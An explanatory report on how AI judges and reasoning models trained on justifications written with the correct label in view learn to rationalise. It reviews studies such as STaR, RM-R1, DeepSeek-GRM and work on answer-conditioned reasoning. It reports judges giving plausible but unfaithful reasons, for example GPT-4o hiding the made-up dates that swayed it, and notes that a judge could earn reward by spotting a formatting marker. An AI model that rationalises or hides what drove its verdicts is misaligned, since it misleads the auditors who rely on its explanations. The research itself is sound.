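# How seeing the correct label biases the justifications of AI judges

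## What is a justification written with the answer in view?

An AI judge is a model that gives a verdict on material such as two chatbot replies to one question, or a possibly fake photograph. The verdict may be a score, a choice or a class. Most judges also write a few sentences explaining the verdict, which this report calls the justification and papers also call a rationale, critique or explanation. The practice got its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model), from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and it spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

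Developers can prompt any general-purpose model to act as a judge. A trained judge is one they have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of judging. The term here includes generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving the score that another model learns from. Each training example has a label, the verdict recorded as correct, such as "humans preferred B" or "this image is fake". Labels can be mistaken, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies in them. Fine-tuning can still help. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a judge of generated images that gave steadier scores than a general model four times its size and worked better as a reward for training image generators.

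People read justifications because a bare score gives them nothing to check. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) argue that anyone who audits an automated evaluation, for compliance monitoring for example, needs to know why the judge ranked one text above another. Wang and colleagues use the justification as feedback, turning their judge's criticisms of an image into a revised prompt for the next attempt.

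Readers also use explanations to decide whether to believe an answer, and there is some evidence that this does harm. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates eight hard exam problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked which answers were correct. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while people who also saw an explanation written afterwards to defend each answer accepted 66.0%. Most of the increase was in acceptance of correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 54% to about 58%, a difference of roughly four responses with 25 people in each group. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 47%. The study used solutions to problems rather than a judge's verdicts, but someone who cannot check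 a verdict is in much the same position.

### Plausible and faithful

A justification is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what actually determined the verdict. It can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws roughly this distinction, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses it.

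A justification can be plausible without being faithful, as an experiment with invented dates shows. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and added a line to the prompt with a made-up date for each answer. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The answers were the same in both cases, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have depended on the date. The justifications mentioned qualities such as clarity and completeness, but never a date.

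A justification can also be faithful without being convincing. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) note in *Opening LLM Judges* that judges sometimes favour the worse answer because of its position or length. If such a judge wrote "I chose A because it came first", the sentence would accurately report why it chose A, but no reader would accept it as a reason to prefer A.

Readers therefore can't establish that a justification is faithful by finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation measures plausibility, because people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also say that a component trained on human-written explanations will tend towards plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. A similar concern applies to a judge trained on written justifications. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees,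 since any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model computed.

Rationalisation is building a justification to fit a verdict already decided by something other than the stated reasons. The verdict may well be right. Tapwal and colleagues call it "rationalization bias" when AI judges systematically produce plausible but unfaithful rationales.

### The contrast in symbols

Let x be the material, y the label and z the justification. A writer who has not seen the label produces a label-blind justification, drawn from P(z | x), the probability distribution over texts this writer might produce given the material alone. A writer who has seen the label produces a label-conditioned justification, drawn from P(z | x, y).

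Wang and colleagues call these two modes foresight and hindsight. In their work, x is a request together with two images, and the hindsight prompt includes the words "human preference is:" followed by the label. They reveal the label because even strong models often disagree with people about which image is better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for models that solve problems in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They argue that a solver has to search for the answer unless it already knows it, in which case it can justify that answer instead of searching.

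A label that only the writer of the training text sees is privileged information, which means information available when people or models write training text, or during training, but not when the trained model is in use. A working judge has to operate from P(z | x), without the label, because its job is to supply the verdict on a new case.

If a single consistent probability model governed both kinds of writing, Bayes' rule would connect them:

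P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

Here P(y | x, z) is the probability of verdict y once the writer has produced justification z. Under this rule the label only reweights texts that the blind writer might have produced, in favour of those that lead to y. A correct label would filter out mistaken reasoning, while a wrong label would leave mostly mistaken reasoning. Real models are not guaranteed to follow this rule. When a prompt reveals the label and asks for a defence of it, a model can write texts that the blind writer would almost never produce. For example, it may state the verdict in the first line and never examine the material.

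### Two answers to 17 × 24

In a simple example, the question is 17 × 24. Answer A is 408, answer B is 418, and neither shows any working. The correct label is "A".

A blind judge has to find something that separates the two numbers. It can work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408. It can also check divisibility by 3. Since 24 is a multiple of 3, the product must be too, and the digits of 408 add up to 12, which is divisible by 3, while those of 418 add up to 13. Comparing last digits wouldn't help, because both answers end in 8. With either working method, the judge could have reached a different verdict. If it adds 340 and 68 carelessly, for example, it may get 418 and prefer B, and a reader can find the mistake if the judge has written down its steps.

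A judge that hasn't seen the correct label can still reach a wrong verdict, because the candidate answers can mislead it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes GPT-4 misgrading a maths question after reading the candidate answers, although it could solve the same question when asked separately. The judge's justification can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That reply may be more useful to a learner than a faithful one. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, make this point with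 5!, where a student gains more from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than from hearing that the model had memorised 120.

A judge that sees the correct label before it writes can skip the multiplication altogether. It might write "Answer A computes the product correctly, while answer B makes a carrying error", which agrees with the label and sounds as if the judge had checked. Yet B showed no working, so the carrying error is a guess. The judge might also do the multiplication properly and write exactly what a blind judge would have written. Seeing the label makes rationalisation possible but not inevitable, and the finished text may not show whether it happened.

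The wrong label, "B", is harder to justify, because correct arithmetic leads to the other answer. The judge can use a false premise and write that 17 × 4 is 78, which gives 418. It can keep the premises true and write a false last step, claiming that 340 plus 68 is 418. It can avoid numbers and praise B for being clear and confident, which is harder to refute. Or it can ignore the label and say that A is right.

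Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, pushed small models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activations. Some of the resulting explanations invented a false premise (one had Lionel Messi playing basketball), and others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, put a wrong answer in place of the correct one in a small model's prompt. The model ended on that wrong answer on most of the questions, but not all (59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, against about 14% by chance). These samples are small, and the models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

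### Three ways the answer can come first

In the multiplication example, the judge saw the label in its prompt. An answer can also come before its reasons in other ways, and most experiments test only one of them.

The writer of the training text may have seen the label. A teacher, usually a larger model, receives x and y and writes z, and a student then learns to produce z from x alone. The student doesn't see the label when it is used, so any damage has to come from habits it learned in training. The cleanest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 maths problems, once without the answer and once with the answer shown and a request to reach it. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On a test of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%,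 and the copy trained on solutions written with it scored 78.9%.

That may or may not carry over to judges. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to select an option, as a judge does when choosing between A and B. But a judge that has to work out 17 × 24 before choosing needs a derivation, and the penalty appeared on tasks that require one.

A judge may also see a label, a cue or a reference answer while judging. A cue is information shown beside the material that is not evidence of its quality, like the dates in *The Silent Judge*. A reference answer is a model solution that the judge is supposed to use for comparison. None of this is privileged information in the sense above, because the judge has it at the time of use. The effects vary. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a wrong value planted in the reference often reversed the verdict,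 while *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found judges disregarding a swapped reference that clashed with what they already knew.

Finally, a model may settle on its own verdict before it explains, without any outside hint. Cox and colleagues tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They fitted a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its internal activations at the last point before the written reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 on most tasks. It scored lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, which makes sense because writing out the reasoning helped most on that task.

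An early verdict can be sound. A judge that has memorized the product of 17 × 24 has its verdict before it writes anything, and that verdict is sound even if the long multiplication that follows played no part in it. An early verdict can also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time on spotting anachronisms, one of the four tasks.

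Evidence about one of these three routes does not necessarily apply to the others, because they call for different repairs. Hiding dates and source names from a judge removes their influence but does not change what the judge learned from label-conditioned text. Training on label-blind text may not help a judge that settles its verdict early. All three routes can also affect the same judge at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a given result. Marioriyad and colleagues showed that GPT-4o's justifications left out a factor that had influenced its verdicts, but they varied only the prompt, so their experiment cannot show whether training taught the model to leave such things out.

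## How do correct labels get into the training of judges?

Most judges learn from preference data. Each record contains a request, two answers and a label for the answer that people preferred, but not the reason they preferred it. A developer who wants a judge that explains its verdicts has to get the explanations from somewhere else.

People can write explanations, but the results are often poor. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times in a public collection of human explanations for common-sense questions. They also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of correct answers, and the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer those from a model with 6 billion parameters to the human ones. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to collect.

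Developers usually have a model write the justifications. The simplest way is to leave the label out of the prompt, let the model judge the case, and then compare its verdict with the label. Developers add the justification to the training set if the verdict matches the label and discard it otherwise. Researchers call this rejection sampling.

Keeping only the sampled judgments that match the label yields few training examples on hard cases. A model that reaches the labelled verdict with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, or fifty if it is right one time in fifty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, allowed three attempts per query and found that on some queries the model could hardly produce a correct result. Leaving those queries out would mean training the judge mostly on cases the model could already handle.

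More attempts also make it more likely that a judge matches the label by luck. A judge that chose between two answers at random would match the label at least once in three attempts on seven pairs out of eight, and its made-up reasons for each match would go into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied text to get more correct answers. The model then reached right answers by wrong reasoning more often, and the models they trained on this text were worse. They name two-way decisions, which include a judge's choice between A and B, as a particular weakness of their method, because chance alone produces so many correct answers with poor reasons.

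Showing the writer the label solves the supply problem. One attempt is usually enough, and hard cases yield text as readily as easy ones.

### Showing the answer after a failure

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early and influential version of this idea, though it trained a model to solve problems rather than to judge. The model first saw a few worked examples and then tried every training question, writing its reasoning before its answer. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. For each question the model got wrong, they asked again with the correct choice marked in the prompt, and kept the new reasoning if it ended on that choice. They then removed the mark, so that the example looked as if the model had found the answer unaided. Finally, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on both sets of reasoning and used that copy to begin the next round.

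They called the second attempt "rationalization". They used the word for everything a model writes with the answer in view, including sound reasoning, and not only for fitting reasons to a fixed verdict. They thought such texts might be a better place to look for useful reasoning.

Accuracy on common-sense questions with five choices rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when the model also learned from its second attempts, which made up 8.5% of the training questions. On school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but second attempts contributed just 0.5% of the training questions there. In addition problems, the model learned sums of several lengths at once when it had second attempts, whereas without them it had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

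These gains are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model learned less from solutions written with the answer in view, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of solution to the same problems. In STaR, the model was shown the answer only to questions it had already failed, so the alternative was to have no solutions to those questions.

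Zelikman and colleagues also recorded a failure that no check on the final answer can catch. In some experiments, they included marked answers in the training examples so that the model could still use them after many rounds. The model appeared to learn that the marked choice was always right. One question was where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, but concluded that the answer was the train station. That was the labelled answer, so this text would pass the filter.

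### Scores, hints and wrong hints

A judge's prompt can also include a known score. *Prometheus* (2023) presents a judge that scores one response at a time from 1 to 5. Its prompt contains the instruction, the response, a rubric describing what earns each score, and a reference answer that gets a 5. The judge has to write its feedback before its score, so the score for the response itself appears only at the end of the judge's output, not in the prompt. The judge is trained and used with the same template.

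In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) put both the correct label and its opposite into prompts for the model that writes the judgments. Their judge, Con-J, learns from pairs of judgments about the same two answers, one reaching the right verdict and the other the wrong one. To get these pairs, they first sampled eight judgments without a hint. If all eight favoured the same answer, they could not form a pair, so they also used two prompts with hints, one stating that answer 1 was better than answer 2 and asking for the rationale, and the other stating the reverse.

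These prompts showed the model the required output format with the verdict already filled in. If the model still failed to produce valid output, Ye, Li and colleagues asked it for only the rationale and inserted that into the template beside the verdict, so in those cases the model never gave a verdict itself.

Training then used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the text with the right verdict more probable relative to its rival. The prompt in this step contained no hint. On comparisons of creative writing, imitating correct judgments without the rival texts raised accuracy only from 53.6% before training to 54.6%. Learning from contrasting pairs raised it to 61.3% when the texts were generated without hints and 72.4% when they were generated with hints. In maths, hints raised accuracy from 77.4% to 85.0%, while in code the gain was about two points and not statistically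 significant. Hints guaranteed a contrast for every pair of answers, so the improvement may come as much from better coverage of hard pairs as from the content of the hinted texts.

Ye, Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade the justifications. As training went on, the justifications became more correct but less consistent with Con-J's own verdicts. In one problem, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line had completed 350 metres a day for three days, and the task was to find how much they had to build on each of the remaining two days. Answer 1 miscalculated 2,000 minus 1,050 as 1,400 and concluded 700 metres. Answer 2 got 950 and concluded 475. Con-J correctly chose answer 2, but its justification called answer 1 "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the subtraction. Ye, Li and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improve faster than the justifications because the labels supervise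 only the verdicts.

### RM-R1: a stronger model explains the label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters in two stages. The first is distillation, the usual name for training a student on a teacher's text. For a request x, two answers and a label l, they ask a model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for reasoning r that justifies why the labelled answer is the preferred one. They then attach the label to the end of it:

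target = r ⊕ l

The symbol ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The student receives the request and the two answers, without the label, and learns to predict the target one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the target | x, both answers, earlier tokens)

Every token has the same weight in this sum. A target may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and only a few for the verdict, so the student mostly learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. Because the label is simply attached, the formula doesn't require the reasoning to support it.

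In their appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a milder procedure than this account, which suggests that the teacher always saw the label. Claude wrote the first version of each text, and about 25% were wrong, mainly on harder chat tasks. Claude presumably did not see the labels, since a writer who knew the answers would hardly be wrong that often. Only the failures went to o3, which received the original prompt, Claude's mistaken reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a corrected version. The final set had about 8,700 examples. If o3 rewrote a quarter of them, roughly 2,200 were written with knowledge of the label.

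Those 2,200 are comparisons on which a strong model disagreed with the label, so they are not a random sample. The model disagreed either because it had overlooked something or because the label was doubtful. o3 had to defend the label in both cases, and the student cannot tell the two apart.

The required format may limit the bias that comes from seeing the label. Under RM-R1's prompt, the judge must solve a maths or code problem itself before assessing the two answers. For chat, it lists criteria, weights them, explains the weights, and then compares the answers using quotations or summaries. A reader can check a worked solution or a quotation. The criteria offer less protection, because a writer who already knows which answer won can choose criteria that favour it.

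Chen and colleagues present one of RM-R1's justifications as an example of high quality. RM-R1 was judging answers to a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and it marked one down for including vision loss, which it called untypical. Retinal damage is a known complication of the disease, so the criticism is debatable at best, but a reader without medical knowledge would probably accept it.

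Distillation improved accuracy somewhat. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% before training, 90.8% after the second stage alone (with a similar prompt), and 91.4% after both stages. In another comparison on the same 9,000 or so examples, a student that learned to produce only the verdict averaged 76.6% over three benchmarks, and one that also learned the reasoning averaged 79.2%. Neither comparison separates the effect of o3's corrections from that of Claude's blind text, so the contribution of the label-conditioned part is unknown.

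### DeepSeek-GRM: hinted and non-hinted text

Liu and colleagues report results for the two kinds of text separately. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria and an analysis, then scores each answer from 1 to 10. The main version has 27 billion parameters.

To make its first training set, they had a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judge each query three times without a hint. They rejected every text whose scores disagreed with the label. If all three agreed with it, they dropped the query as too easy. For a query with two or more answers, a text counts as correct when

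S_j > S_i for every i ≠ j

where j is the answer labelled best and S is the score that the text assigns. Then came hinted sampling, in which the prompt also names the best answer. For one source of data, the hint included how strongly people had preferred it. The model made one hinted attempt per query, and Liu and colleagues rejected the text only if its scores were still wrong.

If answer 2 is the labelled winner, scores of 6 and 8 pass this test regardless of what the analysis contains. When all three attempts made without the label fail, only a text written with the label as a hint can pass. On the hardest queries, the student therefore trains only on texts from a model that was shown the correct label.

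Liu and colleagues write that these hinted samples "sometimes shortcut the generated critique, especially for reasoning tasks", and give this as a reason for further training by reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned versions of the judge with one or both kinds of text left out. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first averaged over four benchmarks and then on one of them, PPE Correctness, whose questions have checkable answers.

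| Judging text used in fine-tuning | Four benchmarks | Checkable answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted and non-hinted | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| Non-hinted only | 68.0 | 58.2 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Neither | 66.1 | 57.8 |

Adding hinted text alone raised accuracy by 1.3 points over using neither kind, and adding it to the non-hinted text raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Non-hinted text alone raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the non-hinted text mattered more because of the shortcuts in the hinted samples.

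The evidence for that explanation is thin. The model made three blind attempts for every hinted one, so there may have been more non-hinted text. The individual benchmark scores for the non-hinted version average 67.7 rather than the 68.0 that Liu and colleagues report, which would halve its lead. On questions with checkable answers, where one would expect shortcuts to do the most harm, leaving out the hinted text lowered scores slightly more than leaving out the non-hinted text.

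More importantly, every figure in the table measures how often verdicts are correct, not the quality of the justifications. A judge could score 68.8 with sound reasons or invented ones, so the gain from hinted text isn't evidence that the judge learned to explain itself better or worse.

One of the errors listed for the finished judge, DeepSeek-GRM, involves a user who complained that a chatbot's real-time cryptocurrency prices were wrong. One reply admitted that it had no access to live prices and explained how to find them. The other apologised and gave a new list of "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the admission by 7 to 5, but the benchmark's label favours the new list. If a case like this appeared in training, a writer who saw the label as a hint would have to justify preferring prices that nobody had checked.

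### Showing a label and scoring with it

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM both finish with reinforcement learning, and here the label has a different job. The judge writes several justifications for the same case without seeing the label (seven in RM-R1, four in DeepSeek-GRM). A program then reads off each verdict and gives a reward:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 otherwise

Training makes texts that received a higher reward than their group's average more probable and the others less probable. The label never appears in the prompt, so the model can't take an argument from it while writing.

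Rejection sampling without hints has the same property, and it corresponds closely to the Bayes' rule formula given earlier. If v(z) is the verdict that text z reaches, keeping only the texts that match the label y means drawing from

P(z | x) × 1[v(z) = y] / P(v(z) = y | x)

where 1[v(z) = y] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This selects among texts that the blind writer already produces. A prompt that reveals the label has no such limit. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, so the judge's writing may end up far from where it began, but the judge still writes every rewarded text without the label.

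Scoring alone can also produce most of the gain in accuracy. When Liu and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on the two kinds of judging text and used only reinforcement learning, the average rose from 66.1% to 68.7%, almost the same as with fine-tuning alone. Using both stages gave 69.9%.

Rewarding a judge for its verdict leaves its reasons unchecked, which limits how well outcome rewards can fix rationalisation. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a preference dataset they wanted to use, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked, and they removed that part. A judge trained on it could have earned full reward by spotting the marker, regardless of what it wrote about clarity or accuracy.

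Another approach hides the label from the model that writes the comments. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model comment separately on each answer's qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They then trained a second model to score each answer from its text and comment, and used the label only to correct this second model when it ranked a pair of answers in the wrong order. The commenting model did the same task on test cases, with the same kinds of information it had during training.

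The benefit depended on the model from which the second model was trained. Comments from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning and code from 54.5% to 75.0% when the starting model was a base model with 7 billion parameters, but lowered it from 90.3% to 87.1% when the starting model was larger and already fine-tuned. This design doesn't guarantee faithful justifications either, because the second model also reads the answer and can base its score on that, regardless of the comment.

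Developers still show correct labels to the models that write justifications, as Wang and colleagues did in 2026 for RationalRewards. Sampling justifications without showing the label would have yielded little usable text for the images on which strong models disagreed with people.

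## How does reasoning change when the writer can see the answer?

Showing the label to the writer produces more training text, but that text may be worse to learn from. Lee and colleagues tested this with maths problems, where a program can check every final answer.

Qwen3-8B attempted the same 935 problems without the answer (the blind solutions) and with it (the conditioned solutions). Two copies of the model were then trained with identical settings, the blind student on the correct blind solutions and the conditioned student on the correct conditioned solutions. Neither student's prompts included the answer during training or testing.

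On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the blind student scored 95.1% and the conditioned one 78.9%, averaged over three training runs. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% before this training, so learning from its own blind solutions barely changed its score, while learning from the conditioned ones lowered it substantially. Filtering on final answers could not have prevented the drop, because every solution in both sets had passed that filter.

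The damage was larger on harder problems. On the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, both students scored 95.3%, but on the fourth level the blind student scored 95.6% and the conditioned student 74.2%. On 60 problems from AIME, a much harder US competition, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively.

The conditioned solutions were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues tested whether length caused the harm. They cut each blind solution down to the length of its conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0%, so the harm came from the content of the conditioned solutions.

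### Answers that come too early

The most visible difference between the two sets is where the answer first appears. Asked for 17 × 24 and told that the result is 408, a model may open with "the answer should be 408" and then look for steps that end there. Lee and colleagues call a solution answer-first if it states the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. For a set of solutions,

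answer-first rate = number of answer-first solutions / number of solutions

The rate was 26.6% for the blind solutions and 47.4% for the conditioned ones. A blind solution can qualify too, for example when the model finds an easy answer quickly and spends the rest of the text checking it. But 41.9% of the conditioned solutions stated the answer within the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 13.3% of the blind ones.

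To find out whether these solutions caused the damage, Lee and colleagues divided the conditioned set into 438 answer-first solutions and 497 others, and trained a student on each group. The students scored 64.2% and 86.2%. That comparison alone could mislead, because the two groups cover different problems. Even the blind solutions were answer-first on 48.9% of the problems in the early group and on only 6.0% of the rest. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two more students on blind solutions to the same two groups of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems made little difference. Subtracting it leaves

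(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points

The average over three training runs was 16.9 points. Training on the late group also did some harm, since its student scored 8.6 points below the one trained on blind solutions to the same problems.

The blind controls also suggest that giving the answer early is harmless if the writer has worked it out. Nearly half of the blind solutions in the early group gave the answer first, and the student that learned from them still scored 94.0%.

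Lee and colleagues then took the 438 early solutions and deleted the line in each where the correct answer first appears. The typical cut was 302 characters, about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on what remained scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost, or 83%. That recovery is measured from 64.2%, the lowest score of three runs. Measured from their average, it is about 80%.

This result complicates the usual view of rationalised text. Removing a single line from each solution eliminated most of the damage, even though the model had also written the other 98.6% with the answer in view. The steps may therefore have been mostly sound. The student seems to have learned to announce an answer before doing the work, which means guessing when its prompt doesn't contain the answer.

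The conditioned student's test solutions fit that reading. They were answer-first 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the blind student. The conditioned student's solutions were answer-first on 74.2% of the problems it got wrong and 44.7% of those it got right, although hard problems may lead any model to guess early. These percentages overstate the habit because the conditioned student writes longer solutions, so the first 20% covers more text. The gap between the students shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when the comparison uses a fixed number of characters and includes only problems that both students and the untrained model solved.

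The conditioned solutions used in training were shorter than the blind ones, but the conditioned student wrote about 29% more than the blind student when tested. It gave no usable answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. Lee and colleagues argue that the conditioned student had learned from text written with the answer already known, and so never learned to settle on an answer it did not already have. Failures to answer within the limit account for only part of the loss, since the conditioned student still scored 9.5 points lower on problems where both students gave an answer.

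### The request matters more than the sight of the answer

The conditioned prompt contained both the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction.

The penalty was 16.2 points with the original request to reason towards the answer. It fell to 4.3 points with an instruction to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, and the answer-first rate fell from 47.4% to 36.0%. Two neutral instructions, called "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced the penalty to 1.3 and 0.7 points, respectively.

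The writer could see the answer in all four cases, but the neutral instructions lowered scores by only about a point. Most of the harm from the original instruction, some 15 points, therefore came from its request rather than from seeing the answer. The effect of seeing the answer may be slightly larger than a point. Lee and colleagues trained the neutral students with a memory-saving variant of their method, and a blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in its one run. Measured against that student, the neutral penalties would be nearer two points.

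The derive-first instruction has to tell the writing model to work out the answer, and telling it to hide the answer is probably not enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the writing model received chatbot requests with finished replies and had to write the reasoning in between. One version of the prompt added "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end."

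Peng and colleagues measured how much more certain the model was of each next token when it could see the reply. The added sentence raised their score for dependence on the reply from 47.5 to 52.5, even though the reasoning used fewer words from the reply. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid writing it. The added sentence did not reliably improve the students either. On AIME 2025, one based on Qwen3-8B rose from 33.3% to 35.0%, and one based on the larger Qwen3-32B fell from 56.7% to 52.5%.

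The two findings may not conflict, because the tasks differ. A maths answer is a number, which a model can ignore while it calculates. In Peng and colleagues' work, the answer was an entire reply, which leaves the model much less to derive.

### Other models, and code

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more models. For each one, they first measured how much the answer-first rate rose when the model could see the answer. This measurement requires no training, only a sample of solutions written under each prompt. They then trained a blind and a conditioned copy of each model. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and the accuracies are for MATH-500.

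| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Blind student | Conditioned student | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
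| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The rise and the penalty have a correlation of 0.96. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded their predictions of the penalty before they trained anything. They predicted a penalty of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and found 17.6. Their largest error was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted 24.4 points and found 29.8.

The correlation rests on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. That model scored 77.8% before training, so training on either kind of solution harmed it, and its small penalty doesn't mean conditioned text is safe for it. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points, but both of its students fell below 5% accuracy and Lee and colleagues left it out.

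In these runs, every model was trained on its own text. Developers of judges more often train a student on another model's text, and the penalty also appeared in that setup. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower after training on Llama-Nemotron-8B's conditioned solutions than on its blind ones, and 10.2 points lower when GLM-Z1-9B was the teacher. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B, the penalty varied widely across three runs, at 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

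The result was similar for code, where the "answer" was a reference program. Lee and colleagues kept only solutions whose code passed its tests. After training on 379 problems, the blind student passed 68.3% of the tasks in MBPP+, a set of short programming exercises, and the conditioned student passed 58.8%. The gap ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across runs. It was about the same size on a second set of exercises, but those results were too noisy to be strong evidence. Within the first 20% of the reasoning, 13.0% of the conditioned solutions had copied a piece of the reference program, compared with 1.3% of the blind ones.

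### When showing the answer helps

Many pipelines, including STaR, show the model the answer only for problems it has failed. STaR's accuracy rose, but accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues tried this. They combined Qwen3-8B's correct blind solutions with conditioned solutions to the problems it had failed. Training on the combined set gave 91.2% accuracy, 4.0 points lower than the 95.2% from training on the blind solutions alone. Conditioned solutions made up 45.8% of the combined set. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

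STaR's failed questions would otherwise have had no solutions, unlike those in the main experiment, but this difference does not fully explain why STaR gained. The strength of the model probably matters too. STaR's model got about one school maths problem in ten right, so almost any usable example could teach it something. Qwen3-8B was already near the top of the scale, so its score had more room to fall than to rise.

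Results from other weak models support this. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that almost never solved problems at the hardest level of a maths benchmark. After reinforcement learning alone, it solved 2% of those problems in at least one of four attempts. Adding training on its own explanations of the correct answers raised this to 23%, while adding training on human experts' explanations raised it to 12%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's own explanations being closer to what it would write anyway.

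Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, go further and offer a proof that seeing the answer improves reasoning. They define the utility of a reasoning text z as the probability that the model gives the correct answer y after writing it:

s(z) = P(y | x, z)

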